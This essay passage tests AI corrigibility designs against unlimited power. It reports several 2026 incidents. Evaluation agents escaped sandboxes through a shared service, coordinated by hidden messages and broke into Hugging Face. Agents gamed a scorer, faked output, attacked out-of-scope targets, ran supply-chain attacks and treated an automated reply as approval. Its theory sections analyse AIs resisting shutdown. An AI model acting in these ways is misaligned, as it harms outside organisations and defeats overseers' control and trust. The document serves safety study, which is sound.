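Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Compared with an omniscient system, every adult is a poor judge too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an off switch can still be useful when a robot knows a person's preferences exactly, because the person may know some other fact that the robot doesn't. An omniscient robot would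 already know that fact. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the human signals her preferences. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it remains uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that deliberately keeping the robot uncertain makes it less useful. A robot that is less sure than the evidence warrants consults people unnecessarily and makes worse choices. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

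### Fully updated deference

This problem can arise before a system is omniscient, because the system may be able to predict that it will learn more later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If there were others, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide. Arbital develops this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference.

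The page describes a hypothetical AI that considers three possible goals, exactly one of which is correct, and believes that its programmers know which one. It begins to pursue the first goal, then sees them walking towards the shutdown button. It infers that the first goal is wrong and that the other two are equally likely to be correct. Suppose that outcomes are scored from 0 to 100 by how well they achieve the correct goal. If the AI splits its effort between the two remaining goals, it scores 50. If it shuts down, the programmers will pursue the correct goal less skilfully than the AI could, but they know which one it is, so they score 60. The AI therefore prefers to shut down.

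This works only until the AI thinks of another plan: prevent the shutdown, study the programmers until it knows which goal is correct, and then pursue that goal itself. Even if it loses 5 points by resisting and studying, it scores 95. A weak AI might defer because it can't carry out this plan, but an AI with unlimited power can do so without losing any points.

Developers can't avoid this by making the AI believe that it could never find out which goal is correct. The AI defers to people only because it thinks that what they do depends on which goal is correct. If that is so, it can learn the goal by watching them. If people would behave the same way whatever the correct goal was, the AI couldn't learn the goal from them, but it would also have no reason to trust them with the decision.

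A system that has fully updated is still safe if people's real values were among the possibilities it started with and the evidence led it to them. It is then a sovereign that refuses to shut down only when shutting down would be a mistake. The danger comes from a wrong prior, meaning starting beliefs that exclude the truth or make the system misread the evidence. Astral Codex Ten offers a caricature in which an AI is certain that people want the universe full of paperclips and unsure only about the colour. When they try to switch it off, it asks for their favourite colour. They say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. Its uncertainty about the colour gave it no reason to let them switch it off.

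Carey built a small model of a less obvious error. A person's reward for one course of action is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the AI doesn't account for this possibility. If θ is 1 and the sign is wrong, which happens 5 per cent of the time, the AI calculates a reward of 54 when the person's actual reward is −50. It ignores instructions to shut down, because the wrong formula gives a positive reward for both values of θ. These cases reduce the person's average reward by 2.5 per game. The best possible outcome is worth only 2, so no strategy of hers can make the game worth playing. Further observation wouldn't help the AI, because the error is in the formula that converts its observations into rewards.

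He argued that people want an off switch for when everything else has gone wrong, but a system that decides for itself whether to obey the switch may decide wrongly because of the same fault that makes shutdown necessary. In his model, hard-coding the system to obey the shutdown instruction raises the person's expected reward to 0.9. He would rather rely on one small, verified module than on the system's entire prior.

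*Human Control* (2023) proves that a system in an assistance game always shuts down when a vigilant human would ask it to, provided that four conditions hold. The system must know what the human values, be able to bring about its own shutdown, and know everything that the human has observed. The human must never ask for shutdown when carrying on would be better. Unlimited knowledge and power would satisfy the three conditions on the system, if its starting beliefs were sound enough for it to work out the human's values from what it knew. They would not satisfy the condition on the human, because real people sometimes stop a machine by mistake.

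Russell disputed the objection in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten relays. He said critics underrated the advance of having a machine search for human values, which is much more tractable than finding them all by hand. If someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress, even before anyone computes the digits. He also argued that the AI would let people switch it off, because it would start with a weak prior and converge only gradually.

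Yudkowsky agreed that learning values was progress towards a sovereign, but saw no progress towards an off switch. A perfect learning rule produces a perfect sovereign that still won't let anyone shut it down. If the rule is wrong, the AI learns whatever that rule specifies and acts on it.

Both replies can be right, because they apply at different stages. A system that is far from fully updated may defer to people for years, and its developers could use that time to find mistakes in its prior. Under the omnipotence test they don't have that time, because the system suddenly knows everything. The argument for deference therefore depends on the system's uncertainty about what people want. Without that uncertainty, the system passes the test, as a sovereign, only if its prior is correct.

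### Indifference to the button

Developers can also try to design a system's goals so that it doesn't care whether anyone switches it off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this indifference and lists it as one of three approaches to corrigibility. The other two are uncertainty, as in the off-switch game, and ignorance, where agents behave as if nobody will ever shut them down or modify them. Some common learning methods produce this kind of ignorance because they value each action on the assumption that the agent will remain free to choose its later actions.

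If an agent's method of calculation leaves out shutdown, telling it everything about the shutdown button doesn't change what it does. Unlimited knowledge therefore wouldn't defeat this design the way it defeats one based on doubt. But an agent that ignores the button also has no reason to keep it working.

Indifference has a similar weakness. In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues analysed a scheme in which a system follows its normal goal until somebody presses a button, then switches to the goal of shutting down. When the button is pressed, the scheme also adds points to the system's score to compensate. Suppose a coffee machine expects to score 100 by its normal goal if it carries on, and 10 by its shutdown goal if somebody presses the button. The scheme then adds 90 points for shutting down, which makes the two outcomes equal, so the machine gains nothing by guarding the button or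 by pressing it.

The system loses nothing by removing the button. Carey showed that its behavior depends on tiny differences. If avoiding the button leaves the system slightly worse off, it leaves the button alone and shuts down on command. If avoiding the button leaves it slightly better off, for example because it can reuse the button's hardware, it avoids the button. He saw no reason to expect a loss rather than a gain. An omnipotent system is almost certain to gain, because it needs only one way around the button that leaves it better off.

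His attempts to repair the scheme made the system useless. When he gave it a large reward for shutting down, it shut down even when its goals were correct. He also considered keeping the system exactly indifferent at every moment between shutting down and its best alternative, and having it defer to people whenever two options tied. It would then defer all the time, so nobody would have any reason to give it autonomy.

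The design still assumes that none of the system's options would let it gain from losing its button. This is an assumption about which options the system has, so the design fails the test.

### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a design related to indifference but more robust. An indifferent system needs exactly the right payment. If the coffee machine's payment is 91 instead of 90, it has a reason to get the button pressed, and if the payment is 89, it has a reason to prevent the press. Thornley would instead train a system to have no preference between a shorter and a longer period of operation. Its preferences would be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. Similarly, someone who can't choose between a career in medicine and one in music usually won't decide on medicine because it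 pays a pound a year more. A small error in training is therefore less likely to make the system prefer one period to the other.

The system still has preferences between outcomes of the same length, and these keep it useful. Thornley (2025) proved that such preferences and some further conditions lead a system to maximise expected utility while ignoring how its choices affect the chance of an early shutdown. Suppose a system makes 10 paperclips if it stops early and 100 if it doesn't. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, each outcome has a 50 per cent chance. If it blocks the button, the chance of stopping early falls to 5 per cent, but the effort leaves it with one fewer paperclip either way (9 or 99).

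- Ordinary maximiser: leaving the button alone is worth 55, and blocking it is worth 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 99 = 94.5.
- Thornley's system, with equal weight on each length: leaving it alone is worth 55, and blocking it is worth (9 + 99)/2 = 54.

The maximiser blocks the shutdown button. Thornley's system leaves it alone because, when it compares outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time before shutdown, blocking the button would lose it a paperclip and gain it nothing. The system doesn't have to share people's values or believe that they know better. Thornley intends the design as a further safeguard in case training fails to give a system good goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

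The argument assumes that blocking the button uses up resources, which is reasonable for any real machine because it takes time, energy and attention. A system that can bring about any outcome just by choosing it uses none of these, so blocking the button and leaving it alone are both worth 55, and the system has no reason to leave it alone. If the button's parts could be made into one more paperclip however long the system ran, blocking the button would be worth 56 and the system would do it. Read literally, the omnipotence test defeats the design at the same point where it defeats indifference. For a system with any realistic amount of power, though, Thornley's assumption is much easier to believe than the assumption that a system will never learn what people want.

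A system that accepts shutdown can still do terrible things before anyone presses the pause button. Corrigible systems therefore pass the test only if they also wait for approval before using new powers, or if their goals wouldn't lead them to do harm before someone shuts them down.

### Seeking shutdown

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further and propose systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Developers would get useful work out of such a system by making shutdown depend on the work. For instance, they might promise to switch it off once it has designed a battery. The system would have no reason to keep itself running or to stockpile resources.

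A system whose goal is to be shut down could switch itself off at once if it became omnipotent. Goldstein and Robinson count this as an advantage, because developers could use the goal as a tripwire. The developers might put a means of shutdown behind a security barrier that only a dangerously capable system could get past. If the system suddenly shut down, they would know that it could get past the barrier, and it would already have used that ability harmlessly.

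Less capable systems are more of a worry, as with other designs that are safe only at the extreme. If designing the battery would take a year, breaking the barrier ten years, and frightening the staff into pulling the plug an afternoon, the system would frighten the staff. To get both work and safety, the developers have to make the work the easiest way to reach shutdown, breaking the barrier the next easiest, and threatening people the hardest. They have to maintain that order as the system improves, and it could change if the system becomes better at persuasion than at engineering. Goldstein and Robinson think developers can overcome the problem of a system manipulating people into shutting it down. But if the developers make the harmless route very easy, the system will take it immediately and do no work, like Carey's system with its large reward.

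Whether an omnipotent system passes the test depends on exactly what it wants. If it wants to be off at some moment, it has no further use for its power once it has stopped. If it wants to stay off for as long as possible, it has a reason to deal with anyone who might switch it on again before it shuts down. The design passes with the first, narrower goal and may fail disastrously with the second, although the system would behave much the same with either goal in most trials. Developers therefore have to assume that training has produced the narrower goal, which is much simpler than human values but still cannot be read off a network's weights.

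### A system without goals

Every design discussed so far starts from a system that wants something. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system without wants, called "Scientist AI", that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty, so the system would give probabilities instead of overconfident answers. People could use it to speed up research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm.

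Such a system would give better answers if it had unlimited knowledge, but unlimited power wouldn't lead it to do anything new, because it doesn't rank outcomes and so has no basis for choosing one to bring about. If it really has no goals, it passes the test as directly as any design can. It also remains useful, unlike a program that halts at once.

The main assumption is that training has left the system without goals. Carlsmith warns that some ingredients of agency, such as planning, could in principle arise even in models trained on a task that doesn't look agentic, such as predicting the next word. A system that predicts agents well must contain some model of how agents plan. It could have that model without planning on its own behalf, but developers can't yet inspect a large network and confirm that it only models planning.

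A system's answers can also change the outcomes they predict. Suppose someone asks how likely a run on a certain bank is next week, and the bank's customers will read the reply. If the system says 2 per cent, they stay calm and the answer is accurate, but if it says 60 per cent, many withdraw their money and that answer is accurate too. Something other than accuracy therefore has to determine which answer the system gives, and that could come to work like a preference. The developers could instead ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer. That prediction wouldn't depend on how people react to it, but it may be wrong once they read it.

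The system's users are another risk. Someone could ask which plan would make the most money, carry out that plan, describe the results and ask again. The person and the system together would then pursue a goal, although the system alone did not, and a short program could take the person's place.

When the Scientist AI is used as a guardrail, it has to judge plans from another AI that may be searching for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly rates one harmful plan in ten million as safe. An agent that examined a billion harmful plans before submitting one would find about a hundred that the guardrail would approve. An omniscient guardrail would make no such mistakes, but nothing ensures that the guardrail improves as fast as the agent it is checking.

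## What trained models have shown

Several of these designs would pass the omnipotence test if training had given a network the right goals or habits, but nobody can yet confirm that by reading its weights. No experiment can grant a model omnipotence, and even giving it more power to see what it does is hard to arrange, because a model that would do serious harm with real power can't safely have any. Developers have mostly relied on evidence that their models are weak. In 2026, however, several models got access to real systems outside their tests, and their behavior there is the closest thing to a result that the omnipotence test has.

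### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, explain the difficulty in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. "After" is the period when they could do so if they preferred to. Developers have to do all their safe testing Before, and whatever they learn has to hold After.

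If you were thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, you could first make him the mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses the job. You would learn little if he behaved well, because the townspeople would be watching and could still beat him up and refuse him the real position. He also would not have had the option of using the army to control an election.

Developers could instead convince a weak AI that it has a chance to take over, and train it not to take that chance. But that AI was dumb enough to be fooled, and being told it has a weapon differs from having built one and understanding it in detail. A more ambitious plan is to work out what internal state an AI would enter if it saw a real opportunity, and produce that state in the laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this relies on a theory of how AI minds work, which nobody could have tested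 on an AI that really had the opportunity to take over. The AI's internals may also change as it grows more capable or builds successors.

They compare the developers to scientists who know only Newton's mechanics. Aliens offer these scientists great wealth if they complete an interstellar delivery, and destruction if they fail. The scientists would have an enormous record of correct predictions, but they would fail because Newton's laws break down at very high speeds. Their only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight error in their predictions of Mercury's orbit.

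This argument applies more to good results than to bad ones. If Bob takes bribes in front of the whole town, few people would expect him to behave better once he has an army. Tests at limited power can therefore count against a system even though they can't show that it is safe. The exception is when Bob misbehaves because he thinks the mock job is a game with nothing at stake. A model that thinks it is in a simulation could likewise act worse than it would if it believed the situation was real.

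Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental training run. Suppose a model misuses its power in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, and never in a test it recognises. Researchers will measure a misuse rate of 9.8 per cent if the model recognises 2 per cent of tests, 7.9 per cent if it recognises 20.6 per cent, and 0.1 per cent if it recognises 99 per cent, although it is equally dangerous in all three cases.

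Researchers usually look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes out, so they miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore examined both how readily models distinguish tests from real use and how well they can. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They placed each model in scenarios where it was a research assistant inside an AI company, and checked whether it would sabotage safety research.

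### Arguments from weakness

If developers can't observe a model that has great power, they can try to show that the model has little. They would present the evidence in a safety case, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This reliance on a given context distinguishes it from the omnipotence test, which lets developers assume nothing about the context.

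Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.
- Control: the system could not cause a catastrophe given the measures that restrain it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended.
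- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

Inability and control arguments rest on a limit to what the system can do, so they fail the omnipotence test by definition. A trustworthiness argument could pass, but a deference argument could pass only if the advisers are themselves trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these four kinds of argument in this order as their systems became more powerful, so the ones that could pass come last. Clymer and colleagues also thought that their main templates for a trustworthiness argument would probably need fundamental research advances.

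An inability argument begins with a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. They list ways the system, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe. Then they design simpler tasks that any system capable of carrying out those strategies could also do. The developers train the system on those tasks and show that it still fails. They also have to show that this training would have brought out the ability if it existed, that the system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team finds strategies about as well as the system and its users could. Clymer and colleagues single out this last claim as difficult to justify, since a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy. For instance, it may not foresee how much more a model could do with better "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps.

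Failures are also weaker evidence than they look. If a model fails a task 12 times out of 12, its chance of success could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the chance is below 0.1 per cent, the developers would need about 3,000 failures in a row. Even with a 0.1 per cent chance each, if 1,200 copies of the model tried the task independently, there would be a 70 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

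These bounds have quickly become outdated. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The measurements can therefore show that a model has passed a ten-hour limit, but not that a model is still below a forty-hour limit.

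The news site Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had evaluated before, and concluded that none of its capability figures for Sol were robust. Sol exploited bugs in the tests and used forbidden shortcuts, so its score depended on whether the evaluators counted a successful cheat as a success. Sol's rule-breaking made the measurement unreliable, yet developers most need a reliable bound when a model is inclined to break rules.

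In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for hazardous abilities. OpenAI thus stopped claiming that its best model was too weak to be extremely dangerous in that field. A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On one set of 226 hacking challenges run by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

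AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026 AISI announced that two models had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

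Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of the result's limits: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and it was smaller and tidier than most real ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped to review the design, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Besides underestimating the models, AISI had made a mistake in setting up the network. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the barrier let the models reach internal systems from the start, which the researchers hadn't intended.

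AISI described its figures as a lower bound on what the models can do, but arguing that a model is unable to do something requires an upper bound. A test that a model passes every time gives no information about that upper bound.

### An open connection

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misconfiguration that left an outside firm's testing environment connected to the internet. Safety depended on the assumption that the environment had no connection. Once that was false, nothing else stopped the models from reaching strangers' computers. The disclosure doesn't establish that the models knew whose computers they were, since a model told to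 attack practice targets might mistake a real company for one of them.

AISI had a similar incident, but no barrier failed, because it had given the agents (models working on their own over many steps) internet access on purpose. It was comparing two practice networks, using seven models in 122 runs, when some of the agents attacked real targets on the internet. Most of the reported incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had also switched off the classifiers, the filters that developers add to block harmful hacking. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had allowed internet access, and he thought the attacks were to be expected given both decisions.

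AISI had connected the models to the internet itself, so it couldn't have been relying on their inability to reach it. Its set-up was safe only if an agent given a task inside a practice network would stay within that network. Clymer and colleagues would call this a trustworthiness argument, and the runs refuted it for at least some of the models.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case, in which agents in an internal evaluation got out onto the internet in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code, called a flag. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with the internet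 or the other agents. The sandboxes shared one internal service, from which agents could install software. OpenAI had tested this arrangement, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to reach the internet and to leave one another messages.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents divided the work, and some risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues believe that in many cases the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent could not have achieved alone.

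One of their findings shows almost directly what happens when an option set grows. Early on 11 July, about a fifth of the active agents were working on Hugging Face. Then one of them found a way to read files from its servers and told the others, and the share rose to more than 90 per cent. The agents' tasks hadn't changed that morning, but attacking Hugging Face had become possible.

OpenAI's arrangement depended on the assumptions that no agent could get through the shared service and that the agents could not work together. The second is easy to overlook. If 1,200 isolated agents each have a small chance of finding a way out, the developers expect a few escapes at worst, but if the agents can pass messages, one that finds a way out can share it with the rest.

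According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in a training run began leaving notes in the shared service in May, and staff noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access around the end of that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After the agents' activity crashed the service in early July, OpenAI closed the routes it had found and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found another way to leave messages and another way out, much as Arbital's page on the nearest unblocked strategy would predict. OpenAI didn't detect this later activity until 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began.

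Yudkowsky advises developers to treat the sandbox only as a fallback. Developers who had done so would have taken the signs in May as evidence that they were wrong about the model, not just as a flaw in the sandbox to repair.

OpenAI left out most of the protections it uses in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. In a later test based on the same exercises, running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is good evidence for adding such measures, though OpenAI made the comparison after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If 1,000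 of 20,000 agents would attack something without the measures, about ten still would with them, and in July a single agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

### What the agents were after

Much of the trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join in.

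According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents worked out within four hours how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could cheat on any task by producing the right answer without breaking into anything. A published paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to fool that check. The most common reason they gave for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

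More knowledge would have prevented this harm. An omniscient agent would have known how the scorer worked, submitted its flag and left Hugging Face alone, so the incident belongs with the failures that are worst in the middle of the range. The omniscient agent would still have been cheating, though, and in an exercise where it could cheat only by using somebody else's servers, it would have had the same reason to break in and fewer mistakes to slow it down.

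OpenAI said early on that the models had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt adds that although the agents worked hard to deceive an automatic scorer, they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The lack of malice is some comfort about these agents, but it doesn't count against Yudkowsky's argument, which also applies to AIs without malice, such as his paperclip maker.

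The records fit his picture of search fairly well. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access rights that might be useful to the group later, as a machine that fetches coffee might seek anything that helps it keep fetching. But the records also fit other explanations. The agents may have been repeating a habit more than pursuing a goal. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

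Some agents were also easily led. One recognised that its task gave it no right to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this for authorisation and continued. Other agents refused, and some of them called the attack unethical and left the message board. A few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Because one model was responsible for most of the activity, these differences make it hard to attribute a single motive to that model. An agent's actions seem to have depended partly on what it had been reading.

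The evidence about motive has further weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. They found no case of it lying to them but could not rule out that it had lied. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded output, though only in small and obvious experiments.

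The question closest to the omnipotence test is whether the agents would have done something worse if they had been able to. The Decoder reports that METR had listed this among the questions that an investigation of such an incident should answer. Under the agreement with OpenAI, this investigation did not cover that question or how training had produced the behaviour.

### From inability to control

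eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules by mid-August. OpenAI's technical report on the incident recommends using several overlapping, independent controls rather than assuming that any single one is fully robust. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI describes stricter isolation, encryption of the stored models, monitoring of all model activity (including written reasoning), and an alignment evaluation that models must pass before staff may use them. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold in August while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

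Most of these are control measures, so OpenAI has moved from inability arguments to control arguments, in the order that Clymer and colleagues expected. A control argument makes a severe assumption about motive, that some models will pursue the most damaging strategy open to them. It still depends on a limit to their abilities, because they must be unable to get past the controls.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works as long as the reasoning reveals what the model is about to do. In July, the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating, and OpenAI found that none of their attempts to tamper with records had altered the logs its monitors read. Relying on this kind of monitoring for later models assumes that they will also write down their plans and be unable to change those logs.

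Speed is another limit. OpenAI's staff now have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is a false alarm, and they are supposed to pause the activity if they can't. The agents in July exchanged an average of about 280 messages and files every half hour. Like Yudkowsky's pause button, this procedure works only if nothing irreversible happens before somebody intervenes. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases, which would remove the delay but still require a reliable detector.

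Other changes concern what the models are disposed to do. OpenAI is training them to recognise a broken or impossible task and then ask for clarification or stop safely. It is also building exercises that teach them to keep to their original task and permissions when they encounter new tools, exposed passwords or persuasive peers. This habit would count in a design's favour under the omnipotence test, because a model that has it would leave a new connection unused until somebody approved it. If training instils the habit firmly enough, a developer could make a trustworthiness argument that doesn't depend on the model being weak.

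### Two tests of Astra

OpenAI used a new evaluation, based on the Hugging Face incident, to test whether models would go outside the permitted targets. It gave them difficult or impossible tasks and left out the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went outside the targets in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

AISI tested the same two models before Astra's release and got the opposite ranking. It gave them a cybersecurity task in a simulated environment, with their cyber classifiers switched off, and looked for supply-chain attacks on targets outside the task's scope. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Help Net Security reports that Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, Sol in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive the software's developers.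 After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

Part of the gap between 29.2 and 6.3 per cent may come from ability. If both models tried to attack in 30 per cent of runs, and Astra succeeded in 97 per cent of its attempts but Sol in only 21 per cent, the results would be about 29 and 6 per cent, although the models were equally willing. In that case, Sol would have looked safer because it was worse at hacking, and a developer who relied on its low figure would have been making an inability argument without realising it. But AISI reports that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activity more often than the earlier models, so ability may not be the whole explanation.

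The conflict with OpenAI's result has at least two other possible causes. OpenAI built its evaluation from the July incident while training its next models on the lessons of that incident. A score of zero may mean that the training removed only this kind of misconduct, as the programmers' penalties did with the AI that gave people drugs. AISI says its own methods, which draw on past incidents, could also miss kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

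Alternatively, Astra may have recognised one or both of the tests. AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, and Transformer notes that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. A model that believes it is in a simulation might attack more freely than it otherwise would, or behave better because it thinks somebody is watching. AISI concludes only that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

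The classifiers were off and the models could reach the simulated internet, so only their respect for the scope of their task could keep them from attacking. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably came from a machine. A design that requires approval before the system uses a new power therefore also relies on the system to recognize who is entitled to give approval and to accept only a clear yes.

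## Does the test rule out every practical system?

No useful design described so far passes the omnipotence test unless its developers assume something they can't yet confirm, such as that training has left a network with no goals of its own. This may be because nobody knows how to build a safe advanced AI, or because the test is stricter than safety requires. Someone who suspects the test is too strict can argue that no real system will ever encounter most of the conditions it covers, that people can measure some limits well enough to rely on them, and that banks and governments get by with safeguards that an omnipotent opponent would defeat. A more pessimistic objection is that no advanced system could ever pass, so the test can't help anyone decide what to build.

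### Safety on the inputs a system meets

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses a lower standard. It sets out a six-premise argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. One premise is that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive enough to deploy. A system counts as safe here if it would not seek power in unintended ways on any input it actually encounters in use. An input is anything that reaches the system, such as a question, a web page or a password that somebody has left exposed. A system that would seize power in response to some input can therefore still count as safe if it never receives that input.

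Let *E* be the set of inputs that a system will actually meet.

- Carlsmith's standard: for every input *x* in *E*, the system's response to *x* is not catastrophic.
- Omnipotence test: for every input *x*, including one that gives the system unlimited knowledge and options, its response to *x* is not catastrophic.

Developers can try to meet the lower standard by controlling a system's objectives, capabilities or circumstances, all of which Carlsmith discusses. Developers who apply the omnipotence test have to leave controls on capabilities and circumstances out of the main design.

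The assumption of omnipotence can make the test too strict. Thornley's design fails only because an omnipotent system could block its shutdown button without using any time or energy. Any real machine would have to use some of both, so as long as the button's parts are of no use to the system, the test rejects the design for a fault that no real machine could show.

Carlsmith applies the lower standard to motives in his more recent essay. He asks only that an AI behave safely on the inputs it is actually exposed to that give it an opportunity to go rogue. He compares such an AI to a program that recognises cats in photographs. Someone can alter a picture so that the program misclassifies it when a person wouldn't, but the program may still be reliable enough for everyday use, even on kinds of picture that weren't in its training data.

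Unlike the cat program, which doesn't choose its pictures, an agent partly chooses its own inputs when it opens web pages, runs software or writes to other agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were reading messages that other agents had left for them, and no developer had put those messages in *E*. To say what *E* contains, developers have to predict what the system will do, which is what they wanted to learn from the safety argument.

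Even a fixed *E* is hard to sample. Suppose a dangerous input turns up once in ten million conversations, and developers test the system on a million conversations that represent real use perfectly. The tests have about a 90 per cent chance of including no dangerous input. If the system then handles 100 million conversations a day, about ten of them will include a dangerous input.

The conditions can also lapse. A thief may copy the model's weights, or a customer may connect the model to tools that its developers never considered. Developers who rely on *E* therefore need an accurate description of it, and someone with the authority to withdraw the system when the description stops being true. They would need neither for a design that passed the omnipotence test, so the lower standard means extra work for as long as the system runs.

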